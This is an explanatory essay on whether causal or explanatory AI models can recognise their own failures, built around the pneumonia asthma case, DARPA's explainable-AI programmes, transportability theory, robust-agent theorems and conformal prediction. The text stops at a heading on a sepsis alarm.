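# Causal and explanatory AI models, and whether they can know when they will fail

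## What it means for a system to know when it will fail

In artificial intelligence, an explanatory model represents what produces the observations in some domain, so people can use it to work out why something happened and what would happen if they changed something. Most machine-learning systems instead learn from past examples which patterns go with which answers, and use those patterns to predict. For about a decade, some researchers, a number of them funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, have wanted to move from predictive systems to explanatory ones. One benefit they expect is greater safety, because a system that understands why it reached a decision, or lets its users understand, should also show when nobody should rely on that decision. A medical project from the 1990s illustrates the idea.

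### The asthma rule

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was for hospitals to admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC-ROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC-ROC is here the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

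The team was also trying out a less accurate method that produces if-then rules a person can read. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that one night the method learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients.

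The rule described the records accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that had kept them alive.

Testing the model on patients held back from training could not have exposed this, because those patients came from the same records. The dataset, which Caruana and his co-authors later reused, had 14,199 patients, with 9,847 used for training and 4,352 for testing. The asthmatics in the test set had also received intensive care and tended to survive, so a model that called them low-risk was right about them. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model scores better on such a test if it learns these patterns. A larger sample of the same kind would only have made the rule look more reliable.

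The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have repaired the asthma problem, for example by retraining without the asthmatics, but they worried about what else the networks had learned that no readable rule had happened to reveal. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might learn from this that pregnancy lowers risk. The team used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change.

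Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside a neural network. The 2015 paper says it is certain that the networks had learned the rule, but the slides of Caruana (2017), *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, say they "probably did". This is a good inference, because the pattern improved accuracy and the networks were the most accurate models.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the data with a method that is both accurate and readable. It estimates the probability of death *p* from features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on as

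log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, which a doctor can inspect by itself, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 46 features and ten such pairs. It scored about 0.86, slightly better than the four other methods in the comparison, and it had learned the asthma rule again. It had also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The suspected cause is the same, early and aggressive care. The readable rules learned in the 1990s had revealed the asthma pattern but missed at least these two.

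The paper's readable model reports associations, and human experts have to work out the causes. The rule learner displayed a pattern, and the doctors explained it from what they knew about how hospitals treat asthmatics. Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what someone intends to use it for. Caruana adds that the same model would have served a health insurer well, because an insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get.

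### Prediction and explanation

Philosophers of science had already encountered this gap between getting a fact right and explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* starts the modern discussion with the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. In their account, explaining a fact means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires. The idea was that an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. If explaining involved nothing more, a good enough predictor would come very close to being an explainer.

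The standard counterexample to Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions is a flagpole. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) retells it in making the case for explanatory AI. A pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, *s* = *h* / tan θ, and the same equation gives *h* = *s* · tan θ. Both deductions are valid and use the law that light travels in straight lines, so both meet the conditions. Yet the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the other way around.

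The difference appears when someone changes the pole or the shadow. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. If someone saws two metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to eight metres. If someone instead points a floodlight at the last two metres of the shadow, it also shrinks to eight metres, and anyone who deduces the pole's height from it will get eight metres when the pole is still ten. That deduction had been reliable on every sunny day until then, and nothing in the equation shows that a floodlight will make it fail.

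An intervention sets a variable from outside, as an experiment does, instead of just observing its value. A causal model consists of a set of variables and a description of which ones directly affect which others, and how. The causal graph is a diagram that shows these direct effects as arrows. For the flagpole, arrows run from the height and the sun's angle to the shadow, and none runs back, which is information the equation lacks.

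A causal model of the pneumonia case needs at least three variables: asthma, intensity of care, and death. Asthma makes death more likely through its effect on the lungs, but it also leads doctors to give more intensive care, which makes death less likely. The records contain only the net result of these two effects, and the protective one was stronger. To decide whom to admit, the hospital instead needed to know the risk of death for an asthmatic it sends home, which is a question about an intervention. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as the claim that a woman with asthma who recovered in intensive care would have died at home. Counterfactuals are harder to establish than the effects of interventions, because nobody can observe what happens to the same woman both in intensive care and at home.

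In these terms, asthma was a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but does not produce it, so it can fail elsewhere. Asthma was a proxy for the care that led patients to survive. The model could hardly have used care directly, because none of the 46 features recorded how intensively the hospital went on to treat the patient.

The problem in the pneumonia case is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Using the model would itself have caused the shift by changing what happens to asthmatics after the prediction, even without the new kinds of patients that people often associate with distribution shift.

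Posner and colleagues blame the brittleness of current systems on this reliance on spurious correlations. They want systems to organise what they learn around mechanisms, which they define as a set of variables paired with the function that transforms them. In a causal model, a mechanism is the rule by which some variables produce another. Mechanisms matter because they can be reused. Asthma affects the lungs in much the same way in every hospital, whereas each hospital has its own rule for admitting asthmatics and can easily change it.

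### What there is to know, and who might know it

"Knowing when it will fail" covers at least three abilities, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

The most modest form of this knowledge is ranking, which means ordering one's own answers by how likely they are to be wrong. AUC-ROC can measure this as the chance that the system's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Good ranking makes it useful for a system to abstain, by declining to answer or passing the case to someone else, when an error is too likely. Ranking is easy to confuse with calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. For example, a system that reports 99 percent confidence in all its correct answers and 98 percent in all its wrong ones ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. If it instead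 reported 90 percent confidence in every answer and got 90 percent of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help identify which answers were wrong.

Another ability is recognising a case unlike those in the training data, called an out-of-distribution input. The pneumonia records contained only adults, so a check on age would catch a six-year-old. Heart rate in the same dataset is a less obvious example. When Caruana and colleagues looked at its curve, they found that no patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had treated every rate in that range as normal and entered a zero. If a hospital recorded the actual number, nearly every ordinary patient would give the model an unfamiliar input, and the researchers could not say what risk it should predict for heart rates in that range.

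The most demanding ability is to say in advance which change in the world will make the model fail. For the pneumonia model, the warning would be that its estimates for asthmatics hold only while hospitals keep treating asthmatics intensively. Such a warning describes a mechanism that the predictions depend on.

Only a warning of that last kind would have helped the asthmatics. Ranking predictions by confidence would not have helped, because the model's data supported high confidence that they were low-risk. Nor would a detector of unfamiliar cases, because an asthmatic with pneumonia looks the same the day after the admission policy changes as the day before. Conversely, someone who knows exactly which policy change would ruin a model still cannot tell which of today's hundred predictions, made under the old policy, are wrong. An experiment that finds one of these abilities is therefore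 weak evidence for another.

It also matters who knows when the system will fail. In the pneumonia project, the developers found out with the doctors' help before any patient was at risk, and developers can correct a curve once for everybody. A user has to judge the case at hand, often quickly, and can do so only if they understand the explanation and it changes what they do. To abstain without supervision, the system itself must contain the information in a form that affects its output. Researchers who promise "knowledge of failure" do not always say which of these they mean, and the programmes that funded the agenda differed on this.

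### DARPA's third wave

John Launchbury, then director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, laid out the agenda in a talk published by Technica Curiosa as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He divided the history of AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote their knowledge down as rules, as in tax-preparation software. The second is statistical learning, which he called "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one of his examples, an engineer added a carefully designed distortion, invisible to people, to a picture of a panda, and a vision system then labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent certainty. This is an extreme failure of ranking, because the wrong answer came with nearly the highest confidence possible. He expected third-wave systems to build their own explanatory models of real-world phenomena over time.

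Launchbury gave two illustrations of what he wanted, and DARPA's documents use the word "explain" for both, although they describe different abilities. In the first, a system that has labelled something a cat can point to the ears, paws and fur that led to the label. This helps a person check the label, but the features are only evidence that the animal is a cat. They don't explain why it is one, just as a flagpole's shadow is evidence of the pole's height but doesn't explain it. In the second, a system recognises handwritten digits using a model of how the hand produces the marks as it moves across the page, so it needs only one or two examples of each digit instead of tens of thousands.

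In the slides *Powerful But Limited*, Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, uses nearly the same scheme and lists "automatic whole-system causal models" among the third-wave technologies. Gunning, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, labels the waves "describe", "predict" and "explain". He also presents Big Mechanism, a programme concerned with causal explanation. It aimed to extract fragments of causal knowledge from cell biology publications and assemble them into models that predict the effects of perturbing a cell.

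The explainable AI (XAI) programme leaned towards the other sense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented to prospective contractors in August 2016, contrasted a user of current systems, who has questions, with a user of the future system, whose answers include "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) put the first statement in the future tense, "I know when you'll fail", which is much more demanding. Neither version distinguishes a doubtful answer from an unfamiliar case or a change in the world.

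The programme was clear, though, that the person who should know was the end user, such as an analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, or an operator who must decide when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to such a person, characterise their strengths and weaknesses and convey how they will behave in future. Causal models were an option within one of three technical strategies. The other two were to change deep networks so that their features are easier to explain, and to infer a readable approximation of a black box from its behaviour. One of the eleven development teams, from Charles River Analytics, built causal models of the machine-learning system by adding and removing concepts and watching the output. Such a model could correctly explain why a network calls asthmatics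 low-risk without explaining why asthmatics survive. The programme began in 2017, and DARPA insisted on experiments with people to find out whether explanations helped them.

In September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years in new and existing programmes. The agency's director, Steven Walker, spoke of machines with "the ability to recognize new situations and environments and adapt to them", which combines spotting an unfamiliar case with adapting to it. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* calls the failure modes of AI "poorly understood" and places the agency's hopes in systems that acquire knowledge through contextual and explanatory models. Not all of the money was for such models. In DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, lists three thrusts, two of which were about making second-wave systems more robust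 and finding new applications for them.

The programme that came closest to the question of failure was Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), which DARPA announced in January 2019. According to DARPA's *CAML*, the system itself would know its abilities, the conditions under which it had learned them and the situations in which its strategies apply, and it would report this to the people working with it. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, imagines a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it tells people from objects in such conditions with 90 percent accuracy, based on more than a thousand attempts, while the other reports 99 percent, based on fewer than a hundred.

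That is useful information, and more than most systems provide. But each car reports only its track record under named conditions, so the rider cannot learn what sort of change would make that record worthless. The pneumonia model had a track record too, and could have reported excellent results on asthmatics, based on real hospital patients.

DARPA now lists both CAML and AI Next as complete, but researchers still want explanatory models. Posner and colleagues propose "mechanistic world models", which would learn variables and mechanisms together and reuse the mechanisms across systems. Their main aim is scientific discovery, and they leave open whether larger predictive models might also develop the abilities they want. But their proposal gives the best reason to think that a model's ability to explain is linked to its ability to know when it will fail.

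### The claim and its weak point

The central claim is that a system that builds an explanatory model of its domain, or lets its users see one, shows when its decisions should not be trusted. This rests on an assumption that Posner and colleagues take from research on causality, that most mechanisms stay the same when conditions change. Suppose a hospital stops sending asthmatics to intensive care. This changes the admission rule but not the patients' lungs. A system that represented the two separately could pick out the predictions that relied on the old rule, keep the rest, and work out the new risk. A system that has learned only one number for "asthma" can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the disease.

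This works if the model contains the right variables. The pneumonia data did not record the care patients received, so a system that drew a causal graph over its 46 features might well have drawn an arrow from asthma to survival. It would then have presented the asthma rule as an explanation, with as much confidence as the neural network had in its prediction, and perhaps more persuasively. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside every hypothesis it considers, and that is when its estimate of its own reliability is least dependable. In the 1990s, doctors who knew what happened on the wards supplied the missing variable. For a learned model to know when it will fail, it would have to supply such a variable itself, or at least give some sign that one is missing.

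## Theorems on what a causal model makes possible

A hospital's records show how patients did under the care they received, but the hospital often wants to know how they would do under different care. Several theorems establish when the records alone are enough to work this out, when a causal graph is also needed, and when new data are needed. These theorems are the strongest support for the idea that causal knowledge helps a system know when it will fail, although each depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

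### What records alone cannot settle

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme for sorting questions into three layers. The first covers associations, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second covers interventions, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped yesterday's headache.

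The theorems in this section assume that a structural causal model generates the data. Such a model has a function for each observed variable, *v*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*pa*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ), which computes the variable's value from its direct causes *pa*ᵢ and unrecorded background factors *u*ᵢ. All randomness comes from the background factors. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the other functions unchanged. P(*Y* | *X* = 1) is the probability of *Y* among the cases where *X* happened to be 1, while P(*Y* | do(*X* = 1)) is the probability of *Y* if someone set *X* to 1 in every case.

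These two probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example from the same chapter, 74 percent of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32 percent of those who don't. But doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, and in this example only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. If everyone took the drug, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it.

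Bareinboim and colleagues can compute those last two figures because they wrote the mechanisms down themselves. Someone who has only the records cannot, because different mechanisms can produce the same records. Suppose half of a group of patients get a treatment, half of the group recover, and the records show no connection between treatment and recovery. Perhaps the treatment does nothing. Or perhaps a quarter of the patients would recover only if treated, but never get the treatment. Treating everyone would leave recovery at 50 percent in the first case and raise it to 75 percent in the second. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which case is true.

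The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. If you draw a structural causal model at random from all the models over some set of variables, using any smooth probability distribution, the probability is zero that its observational facts determine every interventional fact, or that its interventional facts determine every counterfactual one. The result is even stronger for the step from observation to intervention, because for every model there is another that fits the same observational data but implies a different result for some intervention.

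This means that data alone always leave some, though not necessarily all, questions about interventions unanswered, and that answering those requires assumptions or experiments.

Even experiments leave counterfactual questions open. A randomised trial might find that a treatment has no effect on the survival rate. This could be because the treatment does nothing, or because it saves half the patients and kills the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without the treatment in the second. A system therefore needs more than trial results to explain such a death correctly.

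### Carrying a prediction to another hospital

If assumptions are unavoidable, it helps to state them precisely. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers who apply a finding in a new setting tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They instead look for assumptions that would, if true, make a result transportable, meaning that carrying it over to the new setting is justified. They state these assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra marker *S* that points at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked asserts that its mechanism is the same in both.

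An invented version of the pneumonia case shows how this works. In hospital A, 90 percent of asthmatics with pneumonia get intensive care. Of those, 5 percent die, compared with 25 percent of the asthmatics who don't get it. The overall death rate among asthmatics is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 percent, lower than the 10 percent among other patients. Hospital B gives intensive care to only 20 percent of its asthmatics. It has recorded who gets this care but has not yet recorded deaths.

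In the causal graph, asthma affects care, and both asthma and care affect death. The hospitals differ in how they assign care, so the marker points at care and at nothing else. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P_B(death | asthma) = Σ P_B(death | asthma, care) × P_B(care | asthma),

where the sum runs over getting and not getting intensive care. The graph now allows a substitution. No marker points at death, and nothing else in the graph connects the choice of hospital to death except through care. Asthmatics who get the same care therefore die at the same rate in both hospitals, and hospital A's figures can replace the missing ones:

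P_B(death | asthma) = Σ P_A(death | asthma, care) × P_B(care | asthma) = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.21.

So the formula correctly predicts, without any data on asthmatic deaths in hospital B, that 21 percent of the asthmatics there will die. A model that had learned a 7 percent risk from hospital A would underestimate this by a factor of three. It would also rank asthmatics as lower-risk than other patients, when their risk is about twice as high (assuming other patients do equally well in both hospitals).

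Pearl and Bareinboim developed the theory for the harder task of carrying experimental results over to a place where researchers can only observe. They use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. One rule adds or removes an observation, a second exchanges an action for an observation, and the third adds or removes an action. Each rule applies only if certain paths in the graph are blocked.

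*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) states the resulting criterion for transporting an effect. One writes the effect as P(*y* | do(*x*), *s*), where *s* stands for the new place, and tries to rewrite it until *s* appears only in terms that contain no do. Anyone can measure those terms by observing the new place, and the remaining terms come from the experiments in the old one. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that an effect is transportable exactly when such a rewriting exists, and they gave a graphical procedure that produces the formula whenever there is one. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) shows how to decide transportability for any selection diagram and includes examples in which transport is impossible.

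### A proof that no formula exists

Now suppose that the severity of the pneumonia affects both who gets intensive care and who dies, and that neither hospital records severity. Suppose also that 140 of every 1,000 asthmatics arrive with severe pneumonia and half of these die, the other 860 all survive, and intensive care changes none of these outcomes. Hospital A's doctors give intensive care to most patients but withhold it more often from severe cases, perhaps because they judge some of them beyond help. Hospital B assigns it without regard to severity.

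| Per 1,000 asthmatics | Hospital A: patients | Hospital A: deaths | Hospital B: patients | Hospital B: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, intensive care | 90 | 45 | 28 | 14 |
| Severe, ordinary care | 50 | 25 | 112 | 56 |
| Mild, intensive care | 810 | 0 | 172 | 0 |
| Mild, ordinary care | 50 | 0 | 688 | 0 |

Without the severity column, hospital A's records are the same as before. Of the 900 patients in intensive care, 45 die (5 percent), and of the other 100 patients, 25 die (25 percent). Hospital B still gives intensive care to 20 percent. The formula would still yield 21 percent, but the true death rate in hospital B is now 7 percent.

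The substitution failed because asthmatics in ordinary care are no longer comparable across the hospitals. In hospital A, half of them are severe cases, compared with only 14 percent in hospital B. The error could also go the other way if hospital A's doctors had favoured severe cases for intensive care. The records would then understate the benefit of that care, and the true figure in hospital B could be well above 21 percent.

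These two scenarios prove that the question is not identifiable from the hospitals' records and the causal graph alone. Pearl and Bareinboim call a question identifiable, given some assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the available data also agree on the answer. An arrow in a causal graph permits an effect without requiring one, so both scenarios fit a graph with arrows from severity to care and from severity to death. They agree on everything the hospitals have recorded, but the answer is 21 percent in one and 7 percent in the other, so no formula that uses only those records can be right in both.

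A program that held this graph could therefore report, before hospital B treated anyone, that it could not work out hospital B's death rate from the data it had. It could also explain that this is because the hospitals assign care differently and something unrecorded affects both care and death. A warning about which change in the world will break a prediction is the most demanding kind of knowledge of failure, and confidence scores do not include this information.

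The program could also identify what further data would help. If hospital A recorded severity, its figures would show that intensive care makes no difference within either severity group. Alternatively, hospital A could run a trial that assigned intensive care at random. In that trial, 7 percent of patients would die in each arm, and this figure would also apply to hospital B because hospital B ignores severity when it assigns care.

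All of this depends on the graph being correct. If nobody had thought of severity, the same procedure applied to the simpler graph would have returned the formula and the answer of 21 percent, without any warning. A causal graph often has implications that data can test, such as that two variables are unrelated once a third is held fixed. But the simpler graph has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so it rules out no pattern in hospital A's records, and those records could not have revealed the omission. Only deaths in hospital B could expose the error, once doctors noticed that 7 percent of patients were dying with or without intensive care, instead of the expected 5 and 25 percent.

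A cautious designer might add an unrecorded common cause between every pair of variables. The program would then almost never be wrong, but it would also fail to answer nearly every question, because deriving a formula depends on assuming that some arrows are absent. Pearl and Bareinboim state that no one can deduce such assumptions from non-experimental data, and that the investigator has to defend them on scientific grounds.

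Bareinboim and colleagues accept that programs can often recover fragments of a causal graph from data under fairly mild assumptions, but they also show that data can leave the direction of causation undetermined. In one of their examples, *X* affects *Z*, which affects *Y*. In another, *Y* affects *Z*, which affects *X*. With suitable probabilities, the two produce identical data, although setting *X* changes *Y* only in the first. The theorems therefore establish what follows from a correct graph, but don't provide a way to get one.

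### Whether this needs special causal tools

The hospital calculation used only ordinary probability and one assumption about what stays the same. In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue that causal questions in general can be answered this way. They object to Pearl's claim that such questions require an enriched language with a do-operator, and they recommend writing one joint probability distribution over all the settings of interest, both observed and hypothetical.

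The main example concerns aspirin. A headache has an initial severity *Z*, the person takes a dose *T*, and the headache lasts for a time *Y* = (*Z*ᵇ / *T*ᶜ) × noise. The exponent *c* measures how well aspirin works. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, so in a survey higher doses can go with longer headaches even though aspirin works. In that case, predicting *Y* from *T* alone would make aspirin appear to prolong headaches.

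Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead model two worlds. In one, people choose their own dose, and in the other, someone assigns a dose *t** regardless of severity. They assume that severity has the same distribution in both worlds and that headaches respond to dose and severity in the same way, so both worlds share the same parameters. They estimate these parameters from the survey and use them to compute the expected duration in the second world, which is proportional to (*t**)⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 1, doubling the assigned dose halves the expected duration. They don't need a do-operator, which they regard as a convenient shorthand for specifying the second world.

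The statistician Andrew Gelman has long held a similar view. Replying to Bareinboim in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), he wrote that he finds such problems easier to think about as multilevel models, in which separate settings share some parameters.

This is all consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns what follows from the distribution of the observed data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a hypothetical world and assumptions that link it to the observed one. They say the disagreement is mostly about whether "statistical" should refer only to associations among observed variables. On the substance, they agree with Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations.

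Their argument weakens the contrast between predictive and explanatory systems. To predict correctly at hospital B, a system needs a model that covers both hospitals and shares the right parts between them, but it doesn't need an explicit causal graph. A system that people call predictive could in principle learn such a model.

A probabilistic model can also express a milder form of the impossibility proof. If it includes severity as an unrecorded variable, it will return a range of possible death rates for hospital B. The range won't shrink to a single number no matter how many patients hospital A adds, and its shape will depend on the model's initial assumptions about severity. A wide range is a usable warning. The safety argument for Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio, relies on this kind of uncertainty between rival explanations. But a model that leaves out severity will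 give a narrow range around 21 percent.

### Whether robust systems must have a causal model

The results so far start from a causal model and show what someone can do with it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever generates its data, regardless of how the agent was trained or built.

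In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision, which earns it a utility. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of that of the best possible policy. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or flipping a yes to a no. They also include mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

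The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, as when someone predicts an outcome without influencing it. Second, the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely tuned cases where a variable's effects happen to have no influence on expected utility.

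Under these conditions, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, with regret of at most δ, its policies still determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may omit some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

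The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Take an agent that has to predict, without seeing the patient, whether an asthmatic will die. It gets one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. In the original hospital example, an intervention that denied everyone intensive care would lead to a death rate of 25 percent, so a good agent would predict survival. Now mix in a second intervention under which every patient dies. As its share rises, the agent should at some point switch to predicting death, and an optimal agent does so when the total death rate passes 50 percent. If *q* is the share of cases under the original intervention, the switch comes when

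*q* × 0.25 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 0.5,

which gives *q* = 2/3. An observer who doesn't know the 25 percent can work backwards from the switching point to find it. If the observer repeats the procedure with intensive care for everyone, where 5 percent die, the agent switches at *q* ≈ 0.53. Because the two switching points differ, care must affect death. The general proof fixes all variables except one, so that only its direct causes can influence it, and works backwards through the graph from the utility in this way.

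Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They measured how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities depended on the agent's regret. These environments are tiny, so the test mainly confirms that the mathematics works.

This result implies that low regret under all these shifts would determine the causal model, but the causal hierarchy theorem shows that records alone do not. So training on records alone, without further assumptions, cannot guarantee an agent that does well under all the shifts. Richens and Everitt make the same point about transfer learning, in which a model trained in one setting has to work in another. If a classifier must cope with changes to both features and labels, its training data must reveal whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause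 the features.

The theorem is good evidence that robustness requires causal knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a system with causal knowledge knows its own limits. The agent is told which shift has happened, so it never has to detect one. It outputs a decision but doesn't estimate how likely that decision is to be wrong. The theorem also covers only shifts on which the agent already performs well, which excludes changes such as new variables entering the environment or a biased selection of cases.

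Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, not that the agent has a representation it can consult. An enormous table listing the best decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem. An outside experimenter could reconstruct the causal graph from the table, but the table would contain no mechanism for warning of failure. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could use such reconstruction to extract readable causal models from capable systems, which might let developers see the limits of a system's knowledge. To follow the proof exactly, however, developers would have to observe the system under a very large set of interventions.

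### Agents that pursue goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a* is fixed. A world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

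The agent receives goals made up of a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charging station. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query its policy can recover each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

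For a transition that happens 20 percent of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 19 percentage points when *n* is 11 and at most 6 when *n* is 101. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

This proof also uses a switching point. The experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals that both require returning to a state and repeating an action *n* times. One goal requires a certain outcome to occur at most *r* times, and the other requires more than *r*. A capable agent chooses whichever is more likely. As *r* increases, the agent switches goals near the median number of occurrences, which reveals the probability of the outcome.

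Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. They also prove that agents which pursue only immediate goals need no world model, since such an agent can have an optimal policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities.

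The bound allows large relative errors for rare events, which are often the ones people most want a warning about. This limits what can be concluded from the result about whether an agent can know when it will fail. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.1 percent can be nearly 0.5 percentage points, so an agent could meet the standard and still treat the event as impossible.

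The environment's rules also stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover distribution shift. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can pursue every goal optimally in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other, but would need to know this to adapt if the environment changed. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They also caution that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model, or establish what the agent knows about its environment.

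### A guarantee without a causal model

Vladimir Vovk and his co-workers developed conformal prediction, which gives a guarantee about errors for any predictor, even a bad one, without requiring a causal model. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

The user sets aside *n* cases not used in training and scores how badly each one's correct answer fits the model's prediction. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee assumes that the new case and the *n* earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so it falls at or below the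 threshold, and the set contains the correct answer, with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose hospital A applies the method to 999 of its asthmatics with α = 0.1, and its model gives each of them a 93 percent chance of survival. Each patient's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it is 0.07 for survivors and 0.93 for those who died. About 929 of the 999 survived. The threshold is the 900th smallest score, 0.07, so the set for each new asthmatic contains only "survives". This is right 93 percent of the time, which meets the 90 percent guarantee. If the hospital asks for 95 percent instead, the threshold rises to 0.93 and each set contains both "survives" and "dies", which amounts to abstaining.

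In hospital B, the sets from the 90 percent version would be right only 79 percent of the time, because 21 percent of asthmatics die there in the original example. The doctors would get no warning, because the model doesn't record care and the new patients' data look just like the old patients' data. The guarantee is also an average over cases. If hospital A had calibrated the method on all its patients together, the sets could have been right 90 percent of the time overall but much less often for a small group.

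Statisticians have extended the method to some distribution shifts by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. If the model recorded intensive care, hospital A could give more weight to its asthmatics in ordinary care, so that they count for 80 percent of asthmatics, as in hospital B. This restores the guarantee only if asthmatics who get the same care die at the same rate in both hospitals. The selection diagram represents that assumption when no marker points at death and no unrecorded severity connects care to death.

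## Prediction models moved to new places

Hospitals A and B were invented, so their causal graph was known. Real hospitals adopt prediction models built on other hospitals' patients, usually without a causal graph. Researchers have tracked how some of these models performed.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

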